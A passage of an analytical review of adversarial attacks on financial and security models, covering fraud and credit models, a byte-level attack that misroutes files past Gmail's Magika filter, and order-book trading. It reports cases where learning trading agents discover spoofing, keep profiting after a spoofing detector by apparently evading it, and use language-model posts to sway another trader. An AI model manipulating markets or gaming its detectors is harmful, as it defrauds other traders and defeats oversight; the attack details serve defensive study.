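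Searching for a weakness is much cheaper in card fraud than in a market because the attacker sees the answer to each attempt. If nearly every attempt fails and each card allows three, 1,000 queries would use about 333 cards and cost roughly $7,000. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 answers would cost $800,000 in a market. A loan applicant also learns the lender's decision, and a malware sender can check whether a file reached an account they control. An intrusion detector sends its warnings only to administrators, so attackers face the same difficulty as in trading.

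### Data for a substitute model

An attacker who can't make many queries may compute the attack on a substitute model instead. This is easier in trading, where anyone can buy the price history a firm trains its models on. Banks keep their customers' records private, and Lunghi and colleagues consider labelled fraud data very hard for a thief to obtain. If an attacker has such data, using a model without gradients may offer little protection. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) describes computing altered payments on a fraud model that has gradients and using them against one that doesn't.

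*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) studies models that process a bank client's purchases in order. A client can't edit past purchases but can make new ones, so the most realistic attacks only add records at the end. Similarly, an order-book attacker can add orders but can't remove other people's.

Two of the four datasets covered clients' age groups, one covered clients leaving the bank, and one covered defaults on consumer credit. Clients in the credit dataset had an average of 268 purchases.

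| Attacker's access to the credit model | Predictions changed by six added purchases |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 86% |
| A substitute of the same type | 56% |
| A substitute of a different type | 36% |

Hiding the type of model therefore helped, unlike in Nehemya and colleagues' trading experiment. But the attacker still had a great advantage, because the researchers trained the substitute on 35% of the original data, which for the credit model means the records of more than 100,000 clients. An attacker with that much of a bank's data could probably make money more easily in other ways.

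Fursov and colleagues write that changing about two records misleads a model at least 80% of the time. Only one of their main transfer results, for a model that predicts age, reaches that level with so few changes. The success rate also includes predictions that changed from "will repay" to "will default", which no applicant would want.

The amount spent on an added purchase made little difference, because the models relied mainly on the type of shop. This suggests that such attacks can be cheap, but the only test of this was on a model that predicts age, where a client has nothing obvious to gain.

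The added purchases were often easy to detect because the attack kept using the same few types of shop. A separate detector identified them with nearly 100% accuracy. When the attack used a language model to generate more natural purchases, accuracy on the credit data was still 98.8%. Even that may be too low to be very useful, because if one client in 1,000 cheated and the detector was wrong 1.2% of the time, it would flag about 12 honest clients for each one who cheated. The detector also learned from examples of the same attack, and the attacker didn't adapt to it.

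### A malware filter in Gmail

An attacker knew much more in a test of Gmail. Gmail first searches attachments for known malware. A neural network called Magika then helps identify the file type, so that a PDF, for example, goes to a scanner for PDFs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika because a file sent to the wrong scanner may escape detection.

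Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same version, so the researchers could carry out a white-box attack on a system in daily use. Trading firms' secrecy normally prevents such attacks on their models. The researchers changed only bytes that a file doesn't need, such as those in comments, so that it would still open and work.

Changing 13 bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of files across seven common formats, and with more changes the attack always worked. In an earlier test that allowed edits that might break the file, changing five bytes was enough to reach 90%. Realistic constraints made this attack only slightly harder, whereas they eliminated most of the attacks on intrusion detectors. File formats have plenty of spare room, but the features of a network connection depend closely on one another.

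The 90% is the rate for misleading Magika, not for delivering malware. To test the whole pipeline, Nasr and colleagues sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. They had to remove the file's extension, because Gmail also uses extensions to choose a scanner. A recipient might be less likely to open a file without an extension, and some computers wouldn't be able to. They had also chosen a PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise. The test shows that the attack is possible but doesn't give a success rate for the whole pipeline.

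They then tried several defences, assuming that Google would keep its new model private.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model from a different random start | 35% success with 10 bytes, but much higher when the attacker used many substitutes |
| Hide which parts of the file the model reads | Success fell, but many substitutes raised it above 90% |
| Train on altered files | Accuracy on normal files fell from 99% to 97%, or below 90% with stronger training |
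| Scramble the input with a secret key | 20% success with 50 bytes, against 512 substitutes |

Google added the last defence to Gmail, where it applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to the bytes before the model receives them. The attacker can train substitute models with other keys, but changes that cause errors in those models seldom cause errors in Google's.

In the Gmail test, keeping the input secret helped against an attacker with one substitute model but not against one who could train many. This result is also relevant to trading, where Nehemya and colleagues left open whether secret features protect a firm.

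Having to change 50 bytes instead of 13 doesn't by itself make an attack harder. Many files have room for more than 1,000 changed bytes, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their count doesn't fully measure an attacker's effort. The model can still fail when someone changes many bytes at random, and an attacker who obtained the key could still mislead it. The defence's main benefit is that Google can publish one version of Magika without giving attackers a copy of the version that protects Gmail.

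### What EU law requires

Lenders in the European Union will soon have a legal duty to consider such attacks. Article 15 of the 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure and, where appropriate, to have measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The list doesn't name trading models or malware filters.

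The duty was due to begin in August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes full effect. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments are largely cosmetic and mainly buy time.

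Article 15 doesn't set an attacker budget. A lender could test its model against tiny changes to every field, including some that no applicant can alter, and still know little about how the model handles false information an applicant could afford to submit. A list of the fields applicants can change, and what each change would cost them, would let a regulator check whether the lender had tested the right fields.

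## How market data differ from the data of other decision systems

In a bank's record of card payments, one customer's purchase has little effect on another's, and each payment is either fraudulent or not. Market data, by contrast, come from traders reacting to one another. When someone places or cancels an order, the exchange updates the order book, and other traders see the change and decide what to do next. If a pattern reliably predicts a price rise, traders who notice it buy early, and their buying removes most of the opportunity.

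Forecasting models often receive a summary of these events called order-flow imbalance. New buy orders and cancelled sell orders raise it, while new sell orders and cancelled buy orders lower it. It can stay quiet for a while and then jump. *StochLOB* uses Coinbase data to estimate a tail index of 1.62 for the size of the imbalance, where a lower index means more extreme values. Under a pure power law with that index, the largest 1% of values would make up about 17% of the total.

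### What one changed trade is worth

Suppose that a trading model is right with probability p, gains m when it is right and loses m when it is wrong. Its expected gain per trade is

pm − (1 − p)m = (2p − 1)m.

Now suppose that an attack reverses a random share q of its decisions. A decision is then right either because it was right and the attack left it alone, or because it was wrong and the attack reversed it. The new probability of being right is

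p′ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

and putting p′ into the first formula gives an expected gain of

(2p′ − 1)m = (2p − 1)(1 − 2q)m.

Suppose 52% of trades would make money (p = 0.52), each trade gains or loses m, and the attack reverses a random quarter of them (q = 0.25). The share that makes money, p′, is then 0.51, and the expected gain per trade falls from 0.04m to 0.02m. The attack has to reverse a quarter of all decisions to halve the profit because reversing one randomly chosen trade costs only 0.08m on average, since 48% of trades would have lost money anyway.

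On a $2,000 trade in a share that moves by 0.5%, m is $10 and the average cost of a reversal is 80 cents. If a fraud detector lets through a $2,000 payment on a stolen card, the bank can lose all of it, which is 2,500 times as much. The same attack success rate can therefore mean much larger losses for a bank than for a trading firm.

Trading costs leave less room for error when a signal is weak. If each trade costs 0.03m, the model earns 0.01m per trade before the attack and loses 0.01m after it. *TLOB* (2025) finds that forecasting performance deteriorated when only price movements that were large compared with the average spread counted as trends. *Deep limit order book forecasting* finds that high forecasting power doesn't necessarily produce usable trading signals.

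The derivation assumes that reversals are independent of whether a decision is correct and how much money is at stake. An attacker who chooses which trades to reverse breaks that assumption. If the attacker reversed a quarter of all trades, all of them correct decisions, accuracy would fall from 52% to 27% and the model would lose 0.46m per trade. The white-box attacks by Goldblum and colleagues target correct decisions, but they require knowledge of the future. A real attacker could more easily choose trades with large stakes. Because order flow is very uneven, m is unlikely to be constant, and reversing a trade with ten times the usual stake costs ten times as much.

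A card thief can tell which of the bank's decisions are errors without predicting anything, because the thief knows that the payment is fraudulent and that any approval is a mistake.

### Noisy answers and memorisation

A weak signal might also affect how easily an attacker can mislead a model. Goldblum and colleagues' attacks showed that models trained on noisy data can still be sensitive to small changes. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove that wrong training labels make a model vulnerable to adversarial perturbations if it fits every label exactly. Roughly, each wrong label the model memorises creates a small region of wrong answers, and an attacker can push nearby inputs into that region.

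In a market, a price often falls after signals that usually precede a rise. The label recording the fall is correct, but it affects training much as a wrong label would. The theorem matters for a trading model only if the model memorises such cases. Goldblum and colleagues' LSTM probably didn't, since they trained it for only 50 steps, each on 2,000 randomly chosen minutes. Memorising noise doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on ordinary test data, so two models could be equally accurate on that data but differ in how well they resist an attack.

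### Patterns that change

In *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction*, Prata, Masi and colleagues (2023) compared 15 neural networks on order books from Helsinki in 2010, a standard dataset in this field, and from Nasdaq in 2021 and 2022. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's predictions of a class that are right with the share of that class's members it finds. The table gives four of the models, with their ranks in brackets.

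| Model | Helsinki, 2010 | Nasdaq, July 2021 | Nasdaq, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BINCTABL | 82.6 (1st) | 61.2 (1st) | 59.2 (2nd) |
| DLA | 73.4 (2nd) | 57.7 (6th) | 56.6 (8th) |
| DeepLOB | 71.4 (4th) | 59.5 (4th) | 59.5 (1st) |
| Multilayer network | 48.0 (14th) | 55.5 (14th) | 53.1 (13th) |

Five of the 15 models that Prata and colleagues tested scored higher on the 2021 data than on the Helsinki data, so their results don't quite support their conclusion that every model performed significantly worse on new data. The gap between the best and worst models shrank more consistently, from 42 points on the Helsinki data to 8 on the 2021 data. When models are that close, small changes can reorder them. DeepLOB led by 0.3 points in 2022, while scores typically varied by about three points across runs and forecast horizons.

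The results suggest that a design tuned for one market can lose its advantage over other designs in another. They don't show how a model performs over time without retraining, because the researchers retrained the models on each dataset. The datasets differ in exchange and companies as well as year, but *TLOB* also finds that stock prices have become harder to predict over time, with F1 falling by 6.68 points.

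Attacks can also weaken over time, as Nehemya and colleagues' perturbation did over most of their six test weeks. Fraud and malware data change too, partly because criminals adapt to the detectors. Zeng and colleagues list continuous retraining among the features of financial systems that general surveys of attacks leave out. A robustness ranking for any of these systems may therefore hold only for the period of the test.

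### When the correct answer becomes known

A lender can wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, but a trading firm learns much sooner whether a forecast was right. At the longest horizon in *StochLOB*, the correct answer depends on the average price over the next 100 ten-second steps, so it is available after about 17 minutes.

A trading firm may be slow to notice an attack even if it soon learns whether each forecast was correct. The standard error of a model's measured accuracy is about 0.5/√n after n independent forecasts, so a fall from 52% to 51% is twice the standard error only when n reaches 10,000. A bank may wait weeks for a customer to report a fraudulent payment, but one report can identify a specific error.

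The choice of horizon also affects a model's measured accuracy. In the Helsinki data, the correct answer was "stable" for 63% of cases at the shortest horizon and 25% at the longest, so a model that always predicted "stable" would score much higher at the shortest horizon.

A careless split of the data can give one model an advantage over another, though neither the delay nor the horizon obviously does. Two windows that start a second apart contain almost the same prices and usually have the same answer. If the tester trains on one and tests on the other, a model that memorises its training data gets an unfair advantage. *StochLOB* avoids this by keeping each window, and the future prices that determine its answer, within the same part of the data.

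### When an attack changes the correct answer

The usual definition of an adversarial example depends on the correct answer staying the same when the input changes. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, and a thief who changes the device used for a fraudulent payment is still committing fraud.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) makes this condition explicit with an oracle, an ideal judge that gives the correct answer for every input. The oracle can be a person or the unknown rule that connects inputs to answers. Let f(x) be the model's answer and o(x) the oracle's. In an ordinary adversarial example, the model changes its answer although the correct one stays the same:

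f(x + d) ≠ f(x), while o(x + d) = o(x).

In the opposite failure, the correct answer changes and the model doesn't notice:

f(x + d) = f(x), while o(x + d) ≠ o(x).

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives an example in which small changes turn a handwritten 8 into something people read as a 3. The change counts as successful if more than 70% of the people asked agree on a new label. A model that still classifies the image as an 8 is wrong because it is not sensitive enough to the change. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes this failure as complementary to the one caused by too much sensitivity.

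A price forecast is judged against the later price, which an order can change. Suppose a model correctly forecasts little change in Ford's price. An attacker then adds large sell orders, and the forecast changes to "down". If other traders see the orders and lower their prices, the new forecast is correct.

| Forecast after the orders | Future price after the orders | What happened | Result in a test that uses recorded prices |
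|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to "down" | Little change, as recorded | The model was misled | Successful attack |
| Changes to "down" | Falls | The model was right | Successful attack |
| Stays at "little change" | Falls | The model missed a real change | Failed attack |

Scoring forecasts against recorded prices, which don't include the effect of the attacker's orders, could reverse the ranking of two models. For example, both models might forecast 100 windows correctly before an attack, and the attacker's orders might move the price enough to change the correct forecast in 35 of them. If model A changes its forecast in those 35 windows and in five others, while model B changes its forecast in only ten of the 35, a test that uses the recorded prices counts 40 errors for A and 10 for B. With the prices that would have followed the attack, A makes five errors and B makes 25.

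Goldblum and colleagues use the recorded future price as the correct answer, which assumes that the attacker's orders would not have changed it. The extra orders that Wu and colleagues added left the current midpoint unchanged. They could still have changed the later midpoints, which determine the correct answer, but one-share orders probably have little effect. The assumption is harder to defend for a decoy worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. How much the assumption matters depends on how prices respond to orders.

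Altering a private feed avoids the problem because the market stays in state x, so the correct answer is still o(x), however large d is.

A changed input to a credit model can be a false report or a real change in the applicant's finances. An applicant who lies about income is no more likely to repay, so a better score is an error. But an applicant who pays off another debt may be a safer borrower, and the model should respond. A tester who lets the attacker change "existing debt" has to decide which of the two the change represents.

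### One order, many inputs

Zeng and colleagues point out that someone who falsifies a company's accounts has to keep the figures consistent with accounting rules. In a market, the links between inputs can help the attacker, because a single change can alter several inputs at once. Nehemya and colleagues' trading program, for example, calculates averages over five-minute blocks. A false price in a middle block changes that block's average and therefore two of the returns that the model receives, along with a measure of volatility and one of trend.

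Wu and colleagues used one-share orders to show that such links can change which model looks best. The table gives accuracy with the ranked list of prices and with cumulative numbers of shares, before and after the researchers filled gaps on both sides of the order book.

| Model | Ranked list, before | Ranked list, after | Cumulative shares, before | Cumulative shares, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
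| Linear | 53.0% | 49.4% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Multilayer | 60.1% | 50.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| LSTM | 70.7% | 57.8% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| DeepLOB | 77.3% | 51.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

With the ranked list, the LSTM replaced DeepLOB as the most accurate model after the extra orders. DeepLOB's F1 score fell below the linear model's, at 39.6 against 41.5. With cumulative shares, the other three models kept the same ranking.

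Wu and colleagues attribute DeepLOB's collapse partly to its convolutional layers, which apply the same calculation to each group of neighbouring entries. This suits images, where pixels are evenly spaced, but neighbouring entries in a ranked list of prices may be one cent apart or five. The extra orders also narrow the range of prices the model receives, in one example from $9.91–$10.08 to $9.94–$10.06.

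Wu and colleagues call the new formats almost immune to this perturbation, but they chose it to exploit the ranked list and didn't compute an attack against the new formats. They also acknowledge that a small change in price can move shares to different entries in a format with a fixed place for each price, but their extra orders never moved the midpoint. The experiment is strong evidence that a ranking depends on the input format, but weaker evidence that cumulative shares are generally safe.

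### How long a false input lasts

The input format determines how much of the data a false order changes, but the effect can also persist in the model's memory. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, study models that carry a list of numbers, the state, from one time step to the next and update it with each observation. In a simplified, linear version with one layer to read the past and one to produce the forecast, the forecast is

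y = Hu,

where u is the list of recent observations and H is a matrix calculated from the trained model. If the attacker can add any change e with a length of at most 1, the largest possible change in the forecast is

max ‖He‖₂ = σ_max(H),

where σ_max(H) is the most that H can stretch an input of length 1.

H contains repeated products of the matrices that update the state. After 100 steps, the effect of an old observation shrinks to 0.6% of its original size if each update multiplies it by 0.95, but grows to about 130 times its original size if each update multiplies it by 1.05. An attack on an unstable model can therefore do much more damage when the model uses a longer history or forecasts further ahead. Anand and Pappas trained simple models on a noisy sine wave and found that the error under attack rose with the length of both the history and the forecast horizon.

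They also tested the full model on real data, though not market data. The table shows the average forecast error for three series, each in its own units, when the attacker had to avoid triggering a detector.

| Series | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 |

The error for traffic grew almost sixfold, while the error for births barely changed. The detector settings also differed, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Even so, an attack's success on one series is poor evidence of how it would affect another.

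Anand and Pappas limit their attacker by the risk of detection because they consider this more realistic than a limit on size. They then compare two detectors on electricity demand. The average error under attack was 225 with a neural-network detector and 108 with one that checks the forecast error. They prefer the neural network because it allowed less error per unit of attack size, 0.35 against 0.46. But this comparison doesn't fit their limit on the attacker, who may use an attack of any size that goes undetected. The total error is therefore the better measure, and it was lower with the detector that checks the forecast error.

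They also devised an attack that requires no access to the model. It multiplies the recent observations by a common factor, chosen to keep the forecast error just below the alarm threshold. To calculate the factor, the attacker has to know the coming values and assume that the model forecasts them accurately. Electricity demand follows a daily cycle, so the attacker could make a good guess. Nobody can guess future price changes that well, and a model barely better than chance doesn't forecast them accurately. The attack also wouldn't affect a model that receives only returns, because multiplying every price by the same number leaves the returns unchanged. This finding therefore doesn't carry over to most trading models.

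### Inputs that everyone can see

An exchange sends the same data to honest and dishonest traders, so an attacker who places false orders can check that they have appeared in the data the victim receives. By contrast, a card thief cannot see the bank's data.

Public market data make it easier for an attacker to train a substitute model. Comparing two data feeds can expose a false price from a broker, but it doesn't help when the attacker places a real order, because that order appears in every feed.

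The type of data therefore affects which robustness test is relevant. A trading firm that keeps its model secret but uses public data should give more weight to attacks computed on substitute models than to attacks that use the model's own gradient. Goldblum and colleagues' LSTM did worst against the first kind of attack and best against the second. A bank may learn little from either test if its attackers have no data to train a substitute.

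### Which differences could reverse a ranking

| Difference | Effect on a comparison of models | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Low value of each trade | Changes the numbers only, if the attack reverses the same random share of each model's decisions | Report the money lost as well as the decisions changed |
| Memorised noise | Could reverse the ranking | Compare accuracy on training and test data |
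| Changing patterns | Could reverse the ranking | Repeat the attack in a later period |
| Delayed answers | Change the numbers only, if training and test windows don't overlap | Leave a gap between the two periods |
| Answers that the attack can change | Could reverse the ranking | Repeat the test with prices that respond to orders |
| Linked inputs | Reversed the ranking in Wu and colleagues' experiment | Try more than one input format |
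| Public inputs | Could reverse the ranking by making transfer attacks practical | Attack each model through several substitutes |

The evidence is strongest for linked inputs and for the attacker's choice between a model's own gradient and a substitute, because experiments measured a reversal in both cases. For changing patterns, Prata and colleagues found a reordering, but in accuracy without an attack. For answers that change with the attack, there is still only an argument, because none of these experiments compared the same models with fixed and responsive prices.

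## Feedback between attack, decision and data

When prices respond to orders, an attack can affect far more than the model it targets. In the earlier example, a false recall story makes an agent sell its Ford shares. The sale lowers the price, and other traders see the fall and sell too. People who believe the story may also cancel their buy orders, so the attack can change the market before any program trades. A month later, several firms retrain their models on data that include the episode, and the new models may react more strongly to the next false story.

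### What each kind of test includes

A replay backtest leaves out this feedback because its recorded prices can't change. Even if the tester retrains the model every month, the training data come from a market in which the attack never happened.

Some backtests replay every recorded order through a simulated exchange, as Byrd (2025) does in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*. If the tested program buys 300 Ford shares at $9.02, those shares disappear from the simulated book, and the next buyer pays more. But the recorded traders still send the orders they sent that day, including some they would have changed after seeing the price rise.

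| Effect | Recorded prices | Recorded orders in a simulated exchange | Price-impact formula | Simulated traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack changes the market | No | Only the contents of the book | Only through completed trades | Yes |
| The victim's trade changes the price | No | Until recorded orders refill the book | Yes | Yes |
| Other traders respond | No | No | Only as an average | Yes, by the rules the tester gives them |
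| Models learn from the result | No | No | No | Only if the tester retrains them |

### Performative prediction

Machine learning normally assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution. Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the data. D(θ) denotes the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which the owner trains a model, its use shifts the data, and the owner has to retrain it.

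*Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces:

θₛ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₛ).

Retraining a stable model on the data it produces gives the same model. A stable model isn't necessarily optimal, because a different model might produce different data and have a lower loss on that data.

With an attacker, D(θ) becomes D(θ, a), where a is the attacker's strategy. The attacker chooses the a that earns the most against the current θ, and the owner then retrains on the resulting data. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) describes performative prediction as a game between the model's owner and the environment, and the attacker is a part of that environment with its own goal. A test that only computes an attack on one model omits the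 owner's retraining and any attacks that follow.

Suppose that a firm forecasts a daily price rise and buys shares in proportion to its forecast. Without its purchases, the price would rise by 0.10%, and the purchases add half of whatever the firm forecast. If the firm retrains every month, then

next forecast = 0.10 + 0.5 × current forecast.

The forecasts go from 0.10% to 0.15%, then 0.175%, and settle at 0.20%. That forecast is stable and correct, although the firm causes half of the predicted rise.

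If an attacker's decoys add 0.02 percentage points to the daily rise, the forecast settles at 0.24%, which is 0.04 points higher than it would be without the attack. Retraining has therefore doubled the attack's effect. After the attacker stops, the excess halves each month, so a test that ended with the attack would miss these later errors.

If the firm's purchases added 1.2 times its forecast, the forecasts would grow without limit. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) explains that standard convergence proofs require the data to respond weakly enough to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms converges however the data respond. In that setting, according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the owner draws a model at random from a mixture, and the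 mixture is stable rather than the individual model. Neither result guarantees that the firm makes money or resists attack.

### A hundred agents and one false story

In Wang and Saxena's backtest, a false report led one agent to buy about $16,000 of shares at recorded prices. Suppose that each dollar traded moves the price by a fraction k = 0.0000001. For an order of Q dollars,

price move = kQ, and slippage = ½kQ².

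Slippage is the extra amount a buyer pays because the order raises the price. A $16,000 order raises the price by 0.16%, so the buyer pays an average of 0.08% extra, or $12.80.

If 100 such agents act on the same story and buy at once, the formula gives a move of 16%. The average agent pays $1,280 in slippage, 100 times as much as an agent that buys alone. The first order to fill costs $12.80 in slippage, and the last costs about $2,550. Multiplying one agent's slippage by 100 would therefore understate the total, giving $1,280 instead of $128,000.

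The linear formula is itself unreliable for orders that large. *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (2018) found that the price impact of US institutions' orders is roughly proportional to size for small orders, but grows with the square root of size for larger ones. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) puts the change at about 0.05% of trading volume. A common form of the square-root law, which *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) tested on the Tokyo exchange, is

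price move = cσ√(Q / V),

where σ is the stock's daily volatility, V is its daily trading volume and c is a constant close to 1.

If one order moves the price by 0.16% under this law, 100 orders move it by 1.6%. The average price paid is now two-thirds of the way from the starting price to the final price, so slippage is about $17 for an agent that buys alone and $171 for each agent in the crowd. *Co-impact* (2018) found that when many institutions trade at once, the law applies to their combined order, so adding up 100 separate moves of 0.16% to get 16% would overstate the total here.

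The example also works only for a thinly traded stock. With a daily volatility of 2% and c equal to 1, a $16,000 order moves the price by 0.16% only if the stock trades about $2.5 million a day. A hundred such orders would be 64% of a day's volume, all arriving at once. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) limits the law to orders that are a small share of volume and are executed neither too fast nor too slowly, so the 1.6% estimate is also doubtful. The actual move could be larger if the book ran out of sell orders.

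For a stock that trades $1 billion a day, the law predicts that all 100 orders together would move the price by only 0.08%. Someone with a $500,000 position would gain $400 from that move, less than the $500 in trading costs assumed in the earlier profit calculation. The apparent gain in the thinly traded stock is $8,000, but buying a $500,000 position, a fifth of that stock's daily volume, would move the price by about 0.9% before the attack began.

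### Simulated markets with an attacker

A price-impact formula describes the average response of other traders, whereas an agent-based simulation gives each trader a rule for reacting to what it observes. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) used such a simulation to test small computed orders. Each of forty investors either always buys or always sells. A market maker raises its quotes by 10% when the order book holds more buying than selling interest and lowers them by 10% when it holds less, however small the difference.

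The adversary has no access to this rule, so it trains a substitute model to predict the next price move from the order book. It then computes which changes to the book would mislead that model and turns them into one-lot orders. In a comparison run, another agent places one-lot orders at random. Each setup runs for a million trading rounds.

| Result | No extra agent | Random orders | Computed orders |
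|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker's mean profit | 177,000 | 71% of that | 67% of that |
| Market maker's median profit | 54,000 | 95% of that | 92% of that |

Random orders caused most of the damage, and the computation added only three or four percentage points. The adversary lost about 50,000 on average, even against a market maker that moves its quotes by 10% in response to a single lot. The investors' average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000. Miot concludes that adversarial trading can work, but the results support the narrower claim that small orders can hurt a market maker with a crude rule.

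The attack might have done better if the orders had matched the computed changes more closely. The adversary ignored every change to a price, and when a computed change reduced the number of shares on one side, it added an order on the other side instead.

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman) introduced an agent-based model with more careful traders. A later paper with the same title (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) used it to study 28 or 65 traders, each with a noisy estimate of the asset's value. Some traders ignore the order book, while others use recent orders to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted. The spoofer keeps a decoy buy order for 200 units just below the best bid, while everyone else trades one unit at a time.

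A decoy order can harm other traders much more than it profits the spoofer. In the smaller market, a trader who bought a unit, waited and sold it earned 201.8 on average without the decoy and 206.1 with it. In the larger market, the decoy raised the average profit from 46.3 to 50.5. In a separate test where the spoofer only maintained the decoy, traders who used the order book lost 184 in the smaller market, while those who ignored the book gained 19.

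Wang and colleagues then let the traders choose their strategies again, knowing about the spoofer. Fewer used the order book, but in most markets some still did, because it was useful despite the false orders. Spoofing therefore remained possible after the traders had adapted, which a replay backtest could not have shown.

They also tested a market that hides the best few prices on each side. Hiding these prices reduced the price distortion, and attempts to uncover them cost the spoofer more than they earned. When the market hid four price levels, however, many traders stopped using the order book. A single firm can't adopt this defence, because only the exchange decides which prices traders see.

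The simulated spoofer has the great advantages of reacting instantly, so that nobody ever fills its decoy, and of posting a decoy about seven to 17 times the average number of units on one side of the book. *How Many Orders Does a Spoofer Need?*, another simulation, found that a spoofer profits when it displays more orders than are already waiting in the book. Neither study is evidence that decoys below 1% of the book, like those of Goldblum and colleagues, would move the market price.

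A spoofer's genuine orders also affect other traders. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three spoofers in a market of 26 agents. The simplest offered its own units at such low prices that, in most of the markets, its intended victims did better than without it. Two improved spoofers asked for higher prices and did more harm. The best asking price was 10 price steps above the asset's estimated value in the most liquid market and 140 in the least liquid one. A test with only the simplest spoofer would have made the victims look safer than they were.

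### Algorithms that learn to manipulate

A trading algorithm can learn to manipulate prices without being programmed to. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd replaced a hand-written spoofer with a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, and rewarded it only for profit. An agent that could cancel orders learned to spoof and earned about $121,000 a day with its most profitable order size, compared with about $400 a day for an agent that couldn't cancel them. The spoofing agent also had rare but very large losses, probably when other traders filled its decoy orders.

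Byrd then added a spoofing detector that made suspicious actions less attractive to the agent. The average detector score fell from 0.755 to 0.043, but the agent still earned about $22,000 a day. Byrd describes this as profit without spoofing, but the fast traders who read the order book lost about $84,000 on average, compared with $1,800 when the agent couldn't cancel orders. The agent may have learned a form of manipulation that the detector doesn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method can't discourage such behaviour.

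Cartea and colleagues derived conditions under which any market-making algorithm that finds the best strategy will spoof. Nasdaq data from April 2023 met those conditions for every stock they examined, provided the market maker was willing to risk holding enough shares. In Apple's stock, for example, orders to sell immediately arrived about ten times as often when the order book was sell-heavy as when it was buy-heavy. When two market makers' algorithms learned while trading, they coordinated their spoofing. The conclusion assumes that an imbalance created by decoy orders attracts as many orders as a genuine one. Some genuine imbalances reflect news that would attract sellers anyway, so the decoy's effect could be weaker.

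An algorithm may also manipulate prices through completed trades, without decoys. Suppose the square-root law holds for every order, buying one share raises the price by a cent, and these price changes are permanent. Four separate purchases raise the price by four cents, but selling all four shares at once lowers it by only two. The trader buys at an average of about 2.2 cents above the starting price and sells at an average of about 2.7 cents above it. Under a linear rule, both averages would be two cents and the trader would make no profit.

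Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an agent can find a price manipulation strategy. The agent had 21 trading steps and had to begin and end with no shares. At moderate volatility, it learned to make a profit and outperformed a method that was given the correct price impact formula but had to estimate its parameters. At high volatility neither method succeeded, so ordinary price noise gives some protection against manipulation.

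Their simulation probably makes manipulation too easy. It uses an impact exponent of 0.1, much further from linear than the 0.5 that market studies usually find. It also assumes that part of the impact never fades, whereas *The "double" square-root law* (2025) found that the impact of individual orders fades with time.

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) simulated one large institution and 20,000 small traders who tend to buy after prices rise. The institution learned to buy, push the price up, sell, and start again, usually nine times in 2,000 trading days. It earned 37.7% on average, or only about 4% a year.

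Zhou and colleagues report that the self-sustaining cycles disappear under linear impact. But their explanation is inconsistent, because they describe the small traders' market under linear impact as always stable in one passage and unstable in another. They also found profitable strategies when the institution had too little capital to sustain a cycle, so the absence of cycles doesn't prove that manipulation is unprofitable.

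In Byrd's 2025 study, a learning agent chooses about every 30 seconds how many shares to trade and how positive or negative its next social media post should be. A small language model then writes the post. A second trader reads a sample of posts about once a minute and trades on their overall tone. Both trade nine US securities in a simulator that replays recorded orders.

With the posts, the learning agent's average daily profit rose from $533 to $803. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the other trader for its own benefit. But the other trader's average daily loss grew by only about $2.50, so nearly all of the extra $270 must have come from somewhere else. The other trader's orders may have moved the simulated price in the agent's favour, so that the profit came from the recorded traders, who can't react.

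The increase could also be chance. Profits typically varied by about $1,900 between runs of the same security, and there were 180 runs of each kind. If the runs were independent, the $270 increase would be about 1.4 times its standard error. Byrd also measured these profits only on the hour of data used for training.

### The flash crash of 2010

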